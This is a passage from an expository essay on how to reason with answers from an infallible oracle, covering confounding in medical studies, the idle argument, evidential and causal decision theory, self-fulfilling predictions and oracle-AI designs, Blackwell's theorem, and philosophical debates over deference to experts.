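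Medical researchers still find that asthma patients sometimes do better than others, and the wording of their results can suggest that asthma is the cause. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* combines studies of COVID-19 patients in Spain and reports an odds ratio for death of 0.78, saying that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%". An association can't establish that asthma protected anyone. The 22% is also a reduction in the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving), not in the risk. If 20% of the other patients died, an odds ratio of 0.78 would mean that about 16% of the asthma patients did, an 18% reduction in risk. Among hospital patients alone, the odds ratio was 0.73, but selection could partly explain this. If doctors admit asthma patients with milder infections than other patients, those with asthma will tend to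 survive more often, whether or not asthma protects them.

The answer can also depend on how the question groups patients. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment for other differences, patients with stable asthma died within 28 days at 0.65 times the rate of patients without asthma. But for patients having an acute asthma attack, the odds of dying in intensive care were about four times those of patients without asthma, though the estimate is imprecise. An oracle that gave one true figure for all patients with asthma would hide this difference.

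### Questions that separate the cases

To tell these cases apart, you can ask the oracle what would happen if someone changed the thing you are thinking of changing.

| What you suspect | What to ask | True answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden trait explains who accepts and who is content | How many of the thousand would be content if all of them took the job? If none did? | 600 in both cases |
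| Rising emissions lead to the treaty | In what share of countries would emissions rise if all of them had to sign? If none could? | Half in both cases |
| Someone has picked out the promising appeals | What share would succeed if Alexander read every appeal? | Lower than among those he reads now |
| A backup would have produced the same result | Whose bullet killed him? | The first assassin's |
| Treatment is keeping the death rate low | How many asthma patients would die with ordinary care? | 20% |

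An answer about a whole group may not apply to you. If the job made a hundred people content and another hundred discontented, the number of content people would also be 600 in both cases. The original question, "Would I be better off in two years if I took this job than if I stayed?", avoids this problem because it compares two futures for one person.

But pre-emption can still mislead you if you then ask about particular obstacles. Suppose the new firm is going to fail, but if it survived, the commute would ruin your health. If you ask, "Would I be better off in the new job if the firm survived?", the oracle will truthfully say "no", and you may wrongly conclude that the firm is sound.

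## What if the answer is about your own choice, or helps to make itself true?

If an oracle tells you that you will recover from an illness, calling a doctor may seem pointless. The Roman statesman Cicero discusses an old argument for this conclusion in *De Fato* (44 BC). Philosophers called it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all their life.

1. If it is true that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
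2. If it is false that you will recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. It is either true or false, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

One version of the argument appeals to fate, but Cicero notes that it works just as well without fate, as long as "you will recover" has always been true. It therefore applies to anyone who hears a true answer about the future.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some events are destined together. Laius can't be destined to father Oedipus regardless of whether he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be destined to compete at Olympia regardless of whether he has an opponent. Likewise, you may be destined both to call the doctor and to recover. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that a later version of the idle argument does succeed against the Stoics, who thought that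 fate governs everything. But Chrysippus's reply is enough for someone who has only heard a true answer. "You will recover" rules out every future in which you stay ill, but leaves those in which a doctor cures you and perhaps others in which you get better on your own. It doesn't follow that you would still recover if you decided not to call.

### Yankees and Red Sox

Evidential and causal decision theory agreed about the bet on the die, but they can disagree when an answer is about your own choice. Evidential decision theory values an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it, so it weights each outcome by your credence in that outcome given the act. Causal decision theory values an act for its effects, so it holds fixed whatever your choice can't affect and uses your credences about those facts.

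A well-known test case is a baseball bet from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007). Chris Leong's *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* gives the payoffs as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes them. The Yankees win 90% of the games, and you have to bet on one of the teams.

| Your bet | The Yankees win | The Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| On the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

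A bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −0.7. Before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you will win. If it says you will win, a Yankees bet would pay 1 and a Red Sox bet 2. If it says you will lose, a Yankees bet would cost you 2 and a Red Sox bet 1. The Red Sox bet looks better by 1 in both cases, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Someone who always follows this advice loses nine bets in ten.

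Arntzenius argues that learning something shouldn't change the value you place on an act in a way you could foresee. If a friend with your values and beliefs learned more than you and could only advise you what to do, you should follow her advice, and your better-informed future self is like that friend. Evidential decision theory breaks this rule here. Suppose you are equally likely to place either bet, and so equally likely to hear either answer. Under the theory, the Yankees bet is worth 0.7 to you now, but it will be worth 1 or −2 after the oracle speaks, which averages −0.5.

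The first step in causal decision theory is to work out whether "you will win" is evidence about which team will win. If you are undecided, with an equal chance of betting on either team, it is not. The answer could be true because you will bet on the Yankees and they will win (probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), or because you will bet on the Red Sox and they will win (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The Yankees are still nine times as likely to win, so you should bet on them. The same holds after "you will lose".

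If the oracle says "you will win", leaning towards the Yankees as you decide makes you more confident that they will win, so the advice reinforces itself. If it says "you will lose", leaning towards the Yankees is evidence that the Red Sox will win. Once your credence that you will bet on the Yankees passes 1/3, causal decision theory switches to recommending the Red Sox. If you then lean towards the Red Sox, it switches back. According to Chris Leong, Carlsmith's view is that the oracle's prediction makes your decision unstable. Arntzenius considers this kind of instability a real problem for causal decision theory.

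Chris Leong thinks the mistake comes earlier, in assuming that the oracle's answer would still have been true if you had bet differently. The oracle needs to be right only about what actually happens. If it knows that the Yankees will win, and that you will bet on them if it says "you will win", it can truthfully say that. If you would have responded by betting on the Red Sox, it would not have said it. The answers the oracle can truthfully give therefore depend on how you would react to them.

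| How you would react | True answers if the Yankees are going to win | True answers if the Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees whatever it says | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Bet on the Red Sox whatever it says | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Bet on the Yankees after "win", the Red Sox after "lose" | Either | Neither |
| Bet on the Red Sox after "win", the Yankees after "lose" | Neither | Either |

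When neither answer would be true, the oracle has to stay silent, and you can use its silence. Suppose it stays silent only in such cases, and you bet on the Red Sox if you hear "you will win" and on the Yankees otherwise. If the Yankees are going to win, you hear nothing, bet on them and win 1. If the Red Sox are going to win, you gain or lose 2, depending on which of the two true answers the oracle picks. Your average is between 0.7 and 1.1, which is at least as good as always betting on the Yankees.

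A commenter on the post points out that the Red Sox bet would be right if the speaker were promising to fix the game so that you won or lost. A fixer who guarantees that you will win makes his words true whichever team you back, so you should back the one that pays 2. An oracle that only foresees your win gives no such guarantee. Another commenter objects that someone who is still deciding doesn't know which world is actual, and suggests stipulating that the oracle's answer holds for every option. But this treats the oracle as a fixer, so you would again bet on the Red Sox and lose nine times in ten.

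Questions about things your choice can't affect, such as "Will the Yankees win?", are simpler. In another example, from the comments, "The taxi will arrive in one minute" is a good reason to fetch your coat now, but you can't tell from "You will grab your coat in time for the taxi" how long you have.

### Foreknowledge

Gallow calls a belief **foreknowledge** if it is at least partly about the future and was caused by the future events it concerns. His belief that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't count, because past winters caused it. He defends causal decision theory for people with foreknowledge, but he thinks they need to distinguish what they can foresee from what they can control.

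In the easiest cases, your choice doesn't affect what the oracle predicts. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. You shouldn't buy the ticket. But on a version of causal decision theory that used the coin's 50% chance of heads, buying would have an expected value of $25, so you should buy. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed how the coin actually lands, because buying a ticket has no effect on it, and buying then has a value of −$50.

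Deciding what to do is harder when the outcome depends on you. In a case that several philosophers have discussed, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his life savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Like the patient in the idle argument, he may conclude that he can keep his money. Gallow replies that the pauper knows he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does. If he was equally likely to buy the armour or not, he should now be 90% confident that he will buy it, because he wears armour in most of the futures in which he survives.

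Even so, causal decision theory makes the pauper's best choice depend, oddly, on what he expects to do. If he values his life ten times as much as his savings, the theory implies that he should buy the armour when his credence that he will buy it is above 1/5, and keep his money when it is below 1/5. Gallow thinks there is something right in this, since a pauper who survives without armour did save his money. But he also thinks that what is rational shouldn't depend on what you expect yourself to do, and that the pauper should buy the armour either way.

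The oracle might also tell you directly what you will choose. Suppose you can take $1 or $100, and it says you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should still take the $100. As you lean towards the $100, you gain evidence that the prophecy was false or misleading, or that you misremember it, so he says you shouldn't always take your foreknowledge for granted when you deliberate.

Gallow applies the same reasoning to a disagreement with the philosopher Reuben Stern. Suppose the oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken, and you are confident that only smoking could do this. Stern thinks you may as well enjoy smoking, since your lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow replies that if you smoke and die of lung cancer, your choice will have killed you. Deciding not to smoke would give you reason to doubt the prophecy.

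Gallow allows that his oracle can be wrong, but the idealised oracle can't. You could still doubt that you heard it correctly, or that the source really was an oracle, and in practice either mistake would be easier to believe than that you were bound to turn down $99. If we rule out those doubts too, you will take the $1, but the prophecy would still give you no reason to take it and would only show that you are about to make a mistake.

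The philosopher Huw Price disagrees with Gallow about what a choice can control. Gallow illustrates the disagreement with an example he credits to John Roberts. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to put a sticker on one of the gifts when the oracle tells you that the gift you will put it on contains the toy. According to Gallow, Price thinks that putting the sticker on your own gift would cause Santa to have given you the toy, because on Price's subjectivist theory of causation, you have causal control over past events that are correlated with your choice.

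Gallow replies that the sticker would give you good news about the toy but would not help you get it. He asks us to imagine that your sister, who wants you to have the toy, is placing the sticker, and that you can see the toy is already in your gift. If she paid $90 to put the sticker on your gift, you would think she was wasting her money.

If Santa chooses at random, children who always put the sticker on their own gift get the toy half the time, and so do children who always put it on the other one. The oracle can make its announcement to the first group only in the years when the toy is theirs. A defender of Price could answer that a child who has already heard the announcement isn't choosing a policy for every Christmas, and that every child who hears it and then picks her own gift does find a toy. This is true, but it doesn't show that the sticker put the toy there. Gallow's view therefore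 seems better, although it means giving up the strong intuition that you should put the sticker on your own gift.

### Answers that change what they describe

Some answers affect the events they concern, because people act on them. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts that prices will rise, people will buy and drive prices up. Predicting a fall would lead people to sell and drive prices down, so either prediction would be true if the oracle made it.

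Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Let $g(p)$ be the probability that she will succeed if the oracle announces $p$. The announcement is correct only if

$$g(p) = p$$

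Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Heitzig's example has three, at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Announcing 0.40 would be false, because it would discourage people enough to lower the probability to 0.31. Announcing 0.31 instead would lower it to about 0.23. The middle fixed point is unstable. If the oracle announced 0.75 instead of 0.8, the true probability would be about 0.74, and repeated corrections would bring it down to 0.1.

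The economist Oskar Morgenstern and the philosopher Karl Popper had questioned whether public predictions of social events could be correct, since people react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct prediction exists if people's reactions change continuously with the number announced. For a single probability, the proof is short. The difference $g(p) - p$ is at least 0 when $p$ is 0 and at most 0 when $p$ is 1, so if $g$ has no jumps, the difference must be 0 for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Heitzig worries more about there being several correct answers, because the oracle then decides the founder's prospects by choosing one.

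This also makes it harder to infer reasons. If the founder hears "0.1", she may conclude that her product is bad, when the same product would have had a 0.9 chance if the oracle had said so. The same could happen with the job offer if you would do well in the new job only by starting it with confidence. After a "yes", you would take the job, persevere through a hard first year and end up better off. If you took it after a "no", you would give up at the first setback, so you really would be better off staying. The "no" would then be true partly because the oracle gave it, and it would not be a sign that the firm will fail, that the commute is ruinous or that a promotion is coming.

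Accurate medical predictions can do serious harm for this reason. Suppose a hospital asks the oracle which of 100 patients will die, and doesn't treat the ones it names. Fifty would die and 20 would survive whether or not they were treated, and the other 30 would survive only with treatment. If the oracle named only the 50 who would die anyway, the hospital would treat the rest, and they would all survive. If it named those 30 as well, they would go untreated and die. All 100 predictions would be correct in either case, so checking the oracle's accuracy wouldn't reveal the avoidable deaths. The hospital should instead ask which patients would survive with treatment and which would survive without it.

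### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Requiring only that the probability resulting from the announcement lie somewhere in the set would still leave the oracle a choice. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets this condition. The single numbers 0.1 and 0.9 also meet it, and the condition gives no reason to prefer either.

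Heitzig therefore adds a stronger condition. Someone who hears a set might narrow it down and act on only part of it, so the set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result from acting on some part of it. If $f(C')$ is the probability that results when people act on the set $C'$, the oracle should report the smallest set $C$ for which

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is always a smallest one. The parts of $C$ include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so the report always includes the probability that the founder would have if the oracle told her nothing, which is 0.4 in the example. If nobody's reaction matters, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

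The result is simplest if the oracle has to report an interval. Suppose that $g$ has no jumps, that a higher announcement never lowers the founder's chances, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside those its individual numbers would produce. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the no-answer probability to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting that probability. In the founder's case, correcting 0.4 gives 0.31, then 0.23 and eventually 0.1, so the oracle would answer "between 0.1 and 0.4".

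This answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which would also have been correct. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every fixed point, which gives "between 0.1 and 0.9". The narrower answer could lead the founder to give up on a firm that might have had a 0.9 chance, while the wider one gives her very little information. Heitzig's rules take the choice away from the oracle, but its designer still has to choose between the two rules.

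### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Another way to get a single answer is to ask what would happen if nobody read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle that does this. A small, randomly chosen share of its answers is hidden from everyone, and it is rewarded for accuracy only on those. In the paper's experiment, the oracle predicts the profits of fictional companies whose investors and customers react to its predictions. If people read a prediction, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure.

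If a company would make 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the counterfactual oracle answers 6. When people read that answer, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after people read it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. With training, the oracle's error fell to zero on the hidden answers but not on the public ones.

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks the oracle intends to read the answer. This is a good objection if you want a forecast. But 6 is the true answer to "How much would the company make if nobody read your answer?" It is also a better guide to the company itself, because 4.5 of the 10.5 comes from people's reaction to the prediction.

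The method can fail if there is more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes point out that each might assume nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If people react to the other oracle's prediction as they did in the experiment, each oracle should predict 0.7 × 6 plus 60% of the other's prediction. The two predictions are consistent only if both are 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling answer the method was meant to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar problem if you respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question.

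### When no answer can be true

Some reactions make every possible announcement false. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When you feed it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A short computer program could do the same. Unless the box malfunctions, no prediction it receives can be correct. More information or computing power wouldn't help the predictor, because the box always acts after receiving the prediction.

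Announcing a probability helps with some devices of this kind. Suppose a box flashes green with probability $1 - p$ when you announce that the probability of green is $p$. An announcement of 0.5 is then correct. But suppose the box always flashes green when you announce a probability below 0.5 and always flashes red otherwise. No announcement is then correct, because the true probability of green is 1 after any announcement below 0.5 and 0 after any other. The 1954 proofs don't apply to this box because the probability of green jumps from 1 to 0 when the announcement reaches 0.5.

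People can behave like these boxes too. If you ask the oracle "Will I take the job?" and are determined to do the opposite of whatever it says, neither "yes" nor "no" can be a true answer. So no oracle can answer every question truly, and we have to either limit the questions or let it stay silent. It could still tell your sister what you are going to do, as long as she didn't tell you until you had decided.

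## When is it enough to follow the answer without knowing the reasons?

If you have a single decision to make, and your reaction to the answer can't change whether it is true, you often don't need the reasons. In the job offer example, suppose staying is worth 0 to you, ending up better off in the new job is worth 10, and ending up worse off is worth −10.

| Possibility | Your credence | Value of accepting | Value of staying |
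|---|---|---|---|
| The new firm fails | 0.10 | −10 | 0 |
| The commute ruins your health | 0.05 | −10 | 0 |
| Staying would bring a better promotion | 0.25 | −10 | 0 |
| None of these | 0.60 | 10 | 0 |

Without the oracle you should accept, because accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the oracle were going to tell you which row was true, you would accept only in the last row, and your expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it were going to say only "yes" or "no", you would accept after "yes" and stay after "no". You would make the same choice in every row as someone who knew which row was true, so your expected value would still be 6.

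The same holds for any single decision. Let $u(a, w)$ be the value to you of option $a$ in state $w$, and let $b(w)$ be the best option in that state. A person who is going to learn the state can expect

$$\sum_w C(w)\,\max_a u(a, w) = \sum_w C(w)\,u(b(w), w)$$

The right-hand side is also what you can expect if an adviser names $b(w)$ and you take it. You would gain nothing by disobeying, because the adviser names an option only in states where no other option is better, so no other option can be better on average across those states.

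The adviser doesn't have to know everything for her recommendation to be enough. Suppose she has read a report that you haven't, she interprets it as you would, and you know nothing that she doesn't. Her recommendation is then worth as much to you as the report, since you would have made the same choice after reading it. This holds only if she considers all your options and ranks them by your values.

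### Obedient recommendations

Game theorists use the same idea to simplify the study of communication. In the 1980s Roger Myerson showed that anything a mediator can achieve by sending people messages, he can also achieve by privately recommending an act to each of them. The recommendations have to be **obedient**, meaning that nobody expects to do better by ignoring them. (In the general result, people also report their own private information to the mediator, and the scheme has to make honesty worthwhile.)

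To see why, suppose you would turn the job down after reading any one of three letters. A mediator could replace whichever letter you would have read with the word "decline". You would still be willing to turn the job down, because declining was your best response to each letter the word could stand for.

A recommendation that you have no reason to disobey can still be worthless to you if the adviser wants something different from you. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied advisers who try to influence someone's decision by choosing in advance how they will inform that person. In a standard example, a drug company wants a regulator to approve a medicine, and the regulator wants only to make the right decision. Both think there is a 1/3 chance that the medicine is good. The company publicly commits to a trial that always reports "good" if the medicine is good, and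 reports "good" half the time if it is bad.

After a report of "good", the probability that the medicine is good is 1/2, so the regulator can't do better than approve it. The company gets its approval 2/3 of the time, compared with 1/3 if the trial made no mistakes. A trial without mistakes would also make the regulator right every time. With this trial, the regulator is right only 2/3 of the time, the same as if it had rejected the medicine without any trial. It therefore gains nothing from the trial, even though it knows how the trial works and follows the results sensibly, and the company, unlike the recruiter who hid a bad survey score, conceals nothing.

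*Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) distinguishes trusting what experts tell us from trusting what they recommend. A singer might believe everything a surgeon says about the survival rates for a throat operation and still have good reason to refuse it, if the surgeon recommended it without considering the singer's voice. If you asked an oracle which option was best, you would need to make sure that "best" meant best by your own values.

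### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 and later generalised shows how far a recommendation can replace full information. It compares sources of information by how useful they are to people who maximise expected utility. One source is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever a person's values, if and only if the second is a **garbling** of the first. That is, someone with the first source's message could produce the second's from it, perhaps using dice, without observing the world again.

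A bare recommendation is a garbling of the full story, because if you knew the firm was going to fail, you could write down "no" yourself. The recommendation is therefore never worth more than the full story, though it is worth just as much for the decision it was made for. But you can't work back from "no" to the firm's failure, so the full story isn't a garbling of the recommendation. By Blackwell's theorem, the full story must then be worth more for some other decision.

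For example, suppose you hear "no", and a friend who works at the new firm asks you whether she should leave. Leaving would be worth 10 to her if the firm is about to fail and −5 if it isn't. Given the "no", the probability that the firm is about to fail is 0.25, so the expected value of leaving is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.25, and she should stay. If you knew the reason for the "no", she could leave only if the firm was going to fail.

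Often neither of two sources is a garbling of the other. For example, you can't work out the oracle's answer to "Would I be content in the job?" from its answer to "Would I be better off than if I stayed?", or the other way round. If you would be content in the job but better off staying, the oracle would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Which answer is worth more depends on what you have to decide.

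### Accepting the job and moving house

Suppose that after hearing "no" you think of an option you hadn't asked about, accepting the job and moving closer to it. Moving would subtract 2 from the value of taking the job and would prevent the ruinous commute, but wouldn't help with the other two obstacles.

| Possibility | Your credence after "no" | Accept as it stands | Accept and move | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
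| The new firm fails | 0.25 | −10 | −12 | 0 |
| The commute ruins your health | 0.125 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| Staying would bring a better promotion | 0.625 | −10 | −12 | 0 |

The "no" settles that you shouldn't accept the job as it stands, but not whether you should accept it and move. On your credences, accepting and moving has an expected value of 0.125 × 8 − 0.875 × 12 = −9.5, so you should stay. Someone who started with a credence of 0.30 in the ruinous commute and 0.05 in each of the other obstacles would now be 75% sure that the commute was the problem. For her, accepting and moving would be worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3, so she should take the job and move, even though the oracle truthfully told her that she would be worse off in it as things stood.

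With three options, you could have expected 6.4 from knowing the reason but only 6 from the answer alone. The difference comes from the 0.05 chance of a ruinous commute that you could have avoided by moving. You can recover the 0.4 without learning any reasons by asking the oracle which of the three options is best. Its recommendation is then enough again, but you have to think of moving house before you ask.

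A "no" can also go out of date. If the firm comes back with a much higher salary, the old answer doesn't cover the new offer. More money might make up for a lost promotion, but it wouldn't help if the firm was going to fail in a few months.

News that would make you doubt a friend's advice can help you infer the reason for an oracle's. Suppose you stay for two years and never get a promotion. If a friend had advised you to stay, you might conclude that he was wrong. The oracle can't be wrong, so the promotion wasn't the reason, and your credences should rise to 2/3 for the firm's failure and 1/3 for the commute. If the firm is still in business, and its survival didn't depend on whether you joined, the commute was the reason, and you could now apply again and move house.

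### Deferring to someone who might be wrong

An ordinary adviser can be worth following because she knows more than you or because she reasons better. The philosopher Ned Hall draws this distinction in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A neighbour who has read a firm's accounts has information you lack, while an accountant who has seen only the figures you have seen may still understand them better.

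Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows why it matters which kind of adviser you have. He normally adopts his weather forecaster's probability of rain as his own, because he trusts both her information and her judgment. But suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. He still trusts her judgment, but he shouldn't believe what she believes. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If $P$ is his credence function, $P'$ is hers, and $X$ is the information that only he has, then

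$$P(H \mid \text{she has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

Elga calls this treating an adviser as a guru. A bare answer doesn't reveal $P'(H \mid X)$. Suppose the forecaster would say 5% either because there are no suitable clouds, in which case seeding does nothing, or because there are clouds that seldom produce rain without seeding, in which case seeding raises the chance to 85%. If you heard only "5%" and thought the two explanations equally likely, your credence in rain should be 45%. If you knew her reason, it should be 5% or 85%. So when you know something relevant that an adviser doesn't, you need her reasons or another conversation with her. You can follow an oracle's answer without either, because the oracle already knows about the seeding.

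Elga thinks people should rarely defer completely to anyone. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose a practical test, under which you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather use her credences than your own. They compare this to giving her "power of attorney". She combines her credences with your values, so it isn't a problem if her own aims differ from yours, as long as she follows your instructions.

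They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Let $X$ be any quantity, such as the amount a bet will pay. Whenever you learn only that the expert's estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, your own estimate should be at least $t$ too:

$$E_{\text{you}}(X \mid E_{\text{expert}}(X) \geq t) \geq t$$

One half of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose the condition fails for some bet, so you would value it at less than $t$ even after learning that the expert values it at $t$ or more. Given a choice between the bet and a fixed sum just below $t$, the expert would take the bet in exactly the cases where you would expect the fixed sum to be worth more, so you wouldn't want her to choose for you.

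Trusting the expert about whether each statement is true isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, where the expert's credences depend on which one is actual.

| Possibility | What a bet pays | Your credence | Expert's credence if A is true | Expert's credence if B is true | Expert's credence if C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
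| B | −3 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | −13 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Expected value of the bet | | −0.26 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In this example, if you learned that the expert was at least 60% sure of a statement, you would always be at least 60% sure of it too, and the same goes for any other percentage. But she would take the bet whichever possibility was true, and you expect to lose 0.26 on it. It therefore makes sense to trust her answers to yes-or-no questions but make this decision yourself.

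You can also have good reason to let someone decide for you even when you wouldn't adopt her credences. The following case uses probabilities from another of their examples. On a quarter of days your forecaster is certain that it will rain, on another quarter she is certain that it won't, and she is always right on those days. On the remaining days she says 60%, but it rains on only half of them. A bet pays you 10 if it rains and costs you 12 if it doesn't.

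- If you decide without her, you should never bet, and you get 0.
- If she decides for you, she bets when she is certain of rain and also when she says 60%. The second kind of bet loses 1 on average, but overall you can expect 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 a day.
- If she tells you her probability and you know that her 60% means 50%, you bet only when she is certain of rain, and you can expect 2.5.

With these probabilities, she would do at least as well as you for any other stakes on rain. *Local Trust* makes the same point about an adviser called Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. Handing her the decision is better than deciding alone, but hearing what she thinks can be better still. Dorst and colleagues note that most deference in real life covers only some questions. You might defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

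### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to your own reasons once you have an authority's answer. In her 2012 book on epistemic authority, Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing the same thing. She calls this **pre-emption**, which is different from causal pre-emption. Her second thesis, quoted with the first in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, is that your reason to believe the authority doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe that instead.

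Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's word is always just one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Nobody tells jurors to stop thinking once an expert testifies, and the two sides often call experts who disagree.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, an adviser does so 90% of the time, and your mistakes are independent of hers.

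| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You are right | 63% | 7% |
| You are wrong | 27% | 3% |

If you always follow someone who is right 90% of the time, you will be right 90% of the time too. If you sometimes trust your own judgment instead, for example in a random half of the cases where you disagree with her, you will be right only 80% of the time. Raz concludes that you can match her record only if you let her judgment replace yours altogether. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light is green 75% of the time. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green only about 75% of the time, which would make them right in 62.5% of cases.

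Lackey replies that you could get the same record by weighing the evidence. When you and the adviser disagree, she is right in 27 cases out of 34, or about 79%, so if you weigh the evidence correctly, you will side with her every time without throwing any reasons away. This reply seems right, and the table suggests a further problem for pre-emption. When you and the adviser agree, the answer is right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%. If her answer replaced your reasons, you would be only 90% sure, which could matter if you needed to be 93% sure before agreeing to an operation. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also finds pre-emption especially problematic when a person and an authority already agree.

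Pre-emption is hardest to defend when the advice is absurd. *Preemptive Authority* considers experts who forecast a rain of millstones. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She thinks you would stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because you would be surer that the advice is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide. But as Lackey points out, you can reach that conclusion only by weighing the advice against everything else you know about pills, which pre-emption rules out. Lackey also worries about people who would not notice anything wrong. Someone who grew up in a cult may honestly judge that he does better by believing its leader than by thinking for himself, and pre-emption seems to make his beliefs rational.

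The best case for pre-emption is that people can be bad at weighing evidence. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's observation that someone who worries that her moral judgment is biased can't rely on further deliberation to be free of the same bias. If you tend to talk yourself out of good advice, you may do better to make a rule of taking it. This gives some people a reason to adopt a rule about some subjects, but it doesn't show that their other evidence has stopped being evidence. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* similarly rejects two general policies: replacing your own evidence with the authority's answer, and adding the answer to it.

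With an oracle, both sides agree about the answer itself. If it says "no", your credence in "no" should be 1 whatever you believed before, and weighing your old reasons can't change that. But you still need those reasons to work out why the answer is "no". Zagzebski can accept this, since she thinks an authority's word makes your other reasons unavailable for weighing on that question but doesn't erase them. You would have to take them up again when you ask why the answer is "no".

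### Is the answer itself a reason?

If a colleague asks why you turned the job down, you might say "because the oracle said no". Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a reason for declining or only shows that there is one. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star hold that a reason to do something is evidence that you ought to do it. The oracle's "no" is excellent evidence that you ought to decline, so on their view it is a reason to decline. John Broome holds that a reason to do something is something that helps explain why you ought to do it. On his view, the firm's coming failure is a reason to decline, and the "no" is only a sign that such a reason exists.

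Suppose a man and a woman both know that the firm is about to fail, but only the woman has heard the "no". If the "no" were a further reason, she would seem to have more reason to decline than he does, which sounds wrong. Kearns and Star can reply that two pieces of evidence don't always give more support than one. A second newspaper that copies its story from the first adds no evidence, and neither does the "no" for someone who already knows that the firm is about to fail.

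Part of the disagreement may come from the two senses of "ought". If you ought to do what is best given all the facts, then the "no" doesn't help explain why you ought to decline, because you ought to have declined even if you had never asked. But if you ought to do what is best given your evidence, then before you asked you ought to have accepted, and now you ought to decline. The only change is that you heard the "no", so in this sense it does help explain why you ought to decline, and Broome's own test would make it a reason.

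A self-fulfilling answer can be a reason even in the first sense. If hearing "no" would make you give up at the first setback, the "no" is part of why the job is a bad choice for you. In every other case, the two accounts agree about what you should do but disagree about whether you have given your colleague the reason or only a good excuse for not knowing it.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (97a–98a), Socrates argues that a true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does, but is easier to lose. A man who has never been to the city of Larissa, but has a true opinion about which road goes there, will guide other travellers as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why anyone should then value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which would run away unless someone tied them down. True opinions do only good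 while they stay, but they tend to escape from a person's mind until he ties them down by working out why they are true.

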